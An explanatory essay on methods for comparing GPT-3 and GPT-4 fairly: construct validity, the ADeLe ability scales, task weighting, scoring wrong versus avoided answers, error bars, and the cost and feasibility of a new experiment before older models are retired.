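METR's 36-fold difference comes mostly from software tasks, and the model it called GPT-3 was a later replacement. A sound comparison across many kinds of task would need the original models, new questions ranging from very easy to very hard, and a rule, chosen before anyone sees the results, for how much each kind of task counts. While both models were on sale, an outside group could have collected most of the answers for a few thousand dollars, but outsiders can now run such a test only on substitutes.

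### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. It uses word problems for schoolchildren and requires the final answer to match exactly. A model can fail because it reasons badly, misreads the problem or writes its answer in the wrong form, and its score doesn't show which.

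*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers handle this, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
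| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Required a structured answer format for at least some questions | 21.1% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for abilities whose meaning is disputed. These percentages are approximate, because the experts often disagreed. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

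Bean and colleagues recommend testing unrelated skills separately. If a benchmark requires a strict answer format, for example, the tester should check whether the model can produce that format on easy material, and allow retries. This would have helped with GPT-3, which lost many points on lettered options. They also warn against reusing human exams without considering how the examiners chose the questions. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

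Another check is whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and only with those. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 benchmarks. The check is difficult to apply to language models because their scores tend to rise together even on unrelated tests.

### Describing questions by what they demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from the questions rather than from correlations between models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question requires. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand)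 to 5 or more. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

The method produces an ability profile in four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates every question on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at about 0.86 with the consensus of five people.
2. The model under test answers all the questions.
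3. For each level of each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the share that the model got right.
4. They fit a curve to those shares:

$$p(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\ell - \theta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success at level $\ell$, and $k$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as the level rises. The model's ability $\theta$ is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

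Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't have changed its ability either, whereas a new model or benchmark can shift every score on the ECI.

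The levels also have a meaning outside the test. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie level $\ell$ to a group of $10^{\ell}$ people that has a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer the question. By that rule, about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a level-3 question and about 3 in 10,000 could answer a level-4 one.

The researchers call this a ratio scale because zero means no demand at all, but there is still more than one way to calculate how many times more capable one model is than another. An ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2, but only a hundredth as many people can answer questions at level 4 as at level 2. Both "twice" and "a hundred times" are defensible, so it is clearer to say that two such models are two levels apart.

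### What ADeLe found for OpenAI's models

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, but not the original davinci or gpt-4-0314. The closest substitutes were davinci-002, which METR also used as a replacement, and GPT-4o, which is stronger than the first GPT-4. The last two columns of the table show how well a program could use the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Prediction, familiar tasks | Prediction, new tasks |
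|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 15.7 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 84.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Davinci-002 had very low abilities on the 18 scales, but its curves also fitted the data worse than most other models' did. Zhou and colleagues explain that it often repeated the prompt instead of answering, because nobody had tuned it to follow instructions. Even a careful description of the questions can't show whether an untuned model failed because it lacked the ability or because it didn't attempt an answer.

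Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and the ability to pick out relevant information improved most in models trained to write a chain of thought. This fits the earlier evidence that storing facts takes parameters, while small models can learn to reason.

The ratings also help to interpret GPT-4's 80-point lead on GSM8K. Its problems rate near the bottom of the reasoning scales and require only elementary knowledge, so the lead shows that GPT-4 had mastered easy multi-step reasoning. It is weak evidence of how far apart the two models were on hard reasoning.

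The prediction figures are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The average across all 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones, was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

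Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The summary probably overstates the result, because that number matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct.

Good predictions also don't prove that these 18 abilities are the right ones, since a program that used only a question's unusualness, length and guessability predicted success fairly well. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones predict performance.

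The team also used the ratings to compare what 14 benchmarks measure with what their designers intended them to measure. Its validity score appears to be the number of abilities both intended and measured, divided by the number either intended or measured. The best benchmark, SciBench, scored 40%, and nine scored zero, including the LSAT, which surely tests some reading and logic. The criterion is strict because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it covers a wide range of difficulty in that ability.

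### Can statistics find the abilities?

Instead of choosing abilities in advance, researchers can infer them from benchmark scores. The ADeLe Team objects that this method finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model in a generation can write grammatical English, or none can plan a long project, the method won't detect that ability.

In 2026, researchers extended the ECI from one ability to four and placed groups of people on the same scales. A single number couldn't describe both people and models. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The new formula was, in effect,

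$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing and $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The four $\theta$ values are the model's abilities, and each $a$ is how much the benchmark depends on one of them. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can compensate for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a model needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

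The four abilities appeared to be abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long computer tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. The best models outperformed every human group on science, but experts still outperformed them on puzzles.

The weakness is that only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each model or group of people. Very different sets of abilities fitted those scores equally well, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each release in a family of models is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups and 18 of the older or smaller models in different places on the scale for long computer tasks.

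Assuming that each release improves on the last is a bad way to measure the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because it builds part of the answer into the calculation, though it may be harmless for ranking new models. For this comparison, I'd put more trust in a measurement based on abilities chosen in advance, provided that both models answer the same questions.

### How much should each kind of task count?

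A profile of 18 abilities is more informative than one number, but anyone who wants a single figure for the gap has to decide how much each task counts, and that choice can change the figure a great deal. The table applies three sets of invented weights to scores from GPT-Fathom.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Equal weights | Mostly everyday questions | Mostly programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
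| TriviaQA | 61.5 | 92.3 | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| MMLU | 34.3 | 83.7 | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 92.1 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 66.3 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| **Gap in points** | | | 57 | 42 | 65 |
| **GPT-4's average divided by GPT-3's** | | | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

However the four tests are weighted, the gap between the models' averages stays between 31 and 80 points, the narrowest and widest gaps on any single test. The ratio of the averages is much less stable, because GPT-3's average approaches zero as programming gets more weight.

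If every task category gets equal weight, the overall score depends on how the tasks were divided into categories. If every question gets equal weight, the score depends on how many questions come from each source. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, 5,631 questions in the ADeLe collection come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That is about 35% of the total, so the overall scores for davinci-002 and GPT-4o depend heavily on exam questions.

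Weighting task types by how often people ask for them would suit someone who wants to know what difference GPT-4 made to its customers. But people mostly ask a model for things it can already do, so these weights would count for little the tasks that became possible only later. The weights would also differ between products, since a product used mainly by programmers gets different requests from one used mainly by students.

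A third option is to measure economic value. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI didn't publish GDPval results for GPT-3 or the first GPT-4. Many of the tasks come with documents or spreadsheets, and GPT-3's input limit was so small that it would probably have failed nearly all of them. A score near zero would have the same problem as its zero on HumanEval.

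The best solution is to publish a separate result for each kind of task, so that readers can apply their own weights. If researchers also want a single overall score, they should choose the weights before they see any results.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, but a user who can't check the answers may be much worse off with a wrong one. In a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, such as "I don't know" or text that ignores the question.

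The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they avoided fewer questions, and many of their attempts were wrong. They still made mistakes on easy questions while solving some very hard ones, so a user couldn't find a difficulty level at which the answers were safe to trust.

A simple score that takes this into account is

$$V = c - \lambda w$$

where $c$ is the share of correct answers, $w$ is the share of wrong ones, and $\lambda$ is the harm from a wrong answer compared with the benefit of a correct one. Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly and avoids the rest, while a new one answers 60% correctly and 35% wrongly. These figures are invented. The new model is 20 points ahead on accuracy. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, its lead shrinks to 5 points. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the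 old model is 10 points ahead.

A sound comparison would therefore report all three kinds of answer. It would also ask each question in several wordings, because a model that answers a set of questions correctly every time is more useful than one that answers twice as many correctly only half the time.

### How many questions?

Few published comparisons of the two models come with error bars. The usual 95% margin on a score $p$ from $n$ independent questions is

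$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

HumanEval has 164 problems, so GPT-4's 66.3% has a margin of error of about 7 points. A model that fails all 164 could still have a true success rate of nearly 2%. GPT-3 solved none, so GPT-4 could be 40 times as likely to solve such a problem, or even 4,000 times.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends comparing models question by question. For each question, the tester subtracts the old model's score from the new one's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. To estimate the average difference within a margin $m$, the test needs

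$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_d}{m}\right)^2$$

questions, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. With MMLU's scores of 34.3% and 83.7%, $\sigma_d$ would be about 0.5 if GPT-4 got right everything that GPT-3 did, and about 0.6 if their successes were unrelated.

| Margin on the gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 380 to 560 |
| ±2 points | 2,400 to 3,500 |

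A test with GPT-Fathom's seven categories would need up to about 3,900 questions to measure the gap between the models in each category with a margin of error of 5 points. If the categories counted equally, the margin on the overall gap would be about 2 points. Comparing the gaps in two categories with the same 5-point margin would take twice as many questions in each.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions share one reading passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the margin of error on popular benchmarks. The simplest solution is to write only one question for each passage.

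Error bars account only for chance variation in which questions the researchers wrote. They don't account for the choice of categories or a bad scoring rule, and METR found that its choice of tasks mattered more than its statistics.

### The experiment

The questions should be new and stay private, so that neither model could have seen them in training. They should also rely only on facts from before GPT-3's training data ended, because otherwise GPT-4 would gain points just for having more recent training data.

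A sound test would also need a wide range of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that the ADeLe collection had too few very easy questions for weak models like davinci-002 and too few very hard ones for the strongest models. A good test would include, in every category, questions that GPT-3 usually gets right and questions that GPT-4 usually gets wrong. Researchers could use the ADeLe scales to choose questions for each level of difficulty.

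To separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning, the experiment needs four models: davinci, text-davinci-001, GPT-4's unreleased base version and gpt-4-0314. Each model would answer every question with and without solved examples, written reasoning and tools, in every combination. That makes eight settings per model and 32 in all. The researchers would publish the limits on tokens and attempts and every answer, so that others could apply a different scoring rule later.

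With 3,900 questions, the full experiment would produce 124,800 answers. OpenAI's retirement notices list prices of $20 per million tokens for davinci and text-davinci-001, and $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for gpt-4-0314. If each answer used 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the base version of GPT-4 cost the same as the tuned one, the answers would cost about $4,000 in total, far less than writing and checking the questions.

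### Can anyone still do it?

Outsiders could use davinci and gpt-4-0314 side by side for less than ten months before OpenAI shut down davinci, along with text-davinci-001, in January 2024. OpenAI later scheduled the substitutes for shutdown too, davinci-002 in September 2026 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests both are gone.

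OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. It doesn't say whether that applies to models this old. In any case, only OpenAI could supply the base version of GPT-4.

Two open models resemble GPT-3 in size. Meta built OPT-175B in 2022 to roughly match GPT-3 and offered it to researchers on request. An international group of researchers released BLOOM the same year. It has 176 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Both are base models, so researchers could use them to measure how much a base model of that size gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or a verifier.

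Substitutes such as OPT-175B and BLOOM can't show what GPT-3 would have scored, because their developers used different training text. BLOOM's covers 46 human languages, whereas GPT-3's was mostly English. Researchers could check how close the substitutes are by running them on the tests that GPT-3 took, with the same prompts. If both models scored close to GPT-3 on those tests, their results on new questions would give a rough range for GPT-3. Nobody can build an equivalent substitute for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about it.

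Researchers can also rescore davinci's saved answers with a more lenient rule, because Stanford's HELM project published them question by question. But they can't use those answers to learn how davinci would have handled a new question or a better prompt.

OpenAI also plans to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Anyone who wants to compare these models with their successors on new questions will need to collect the older models' answers before those dates.
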